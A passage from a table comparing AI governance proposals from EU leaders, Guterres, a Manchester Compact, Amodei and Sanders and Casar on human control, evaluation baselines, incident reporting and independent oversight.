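| EU leaders in Dublin, 13 November | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Guterres, 23 and 24 November | None known | Common baselines and evaluation methods | Transparency about serious incidents and near misses | Credible and independent, at international level |
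| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | None; people must be able to step in | British institute to publish proposals | Quick reports by developers; public informed | Independent experts check developers |
| Amodei's plan, November | None known; government could block risky training | None known | None known | Mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside companies |
| Sanders and Casar, bill of September and later statements | None known; ban and pause instead | None known | None known | New federal department |
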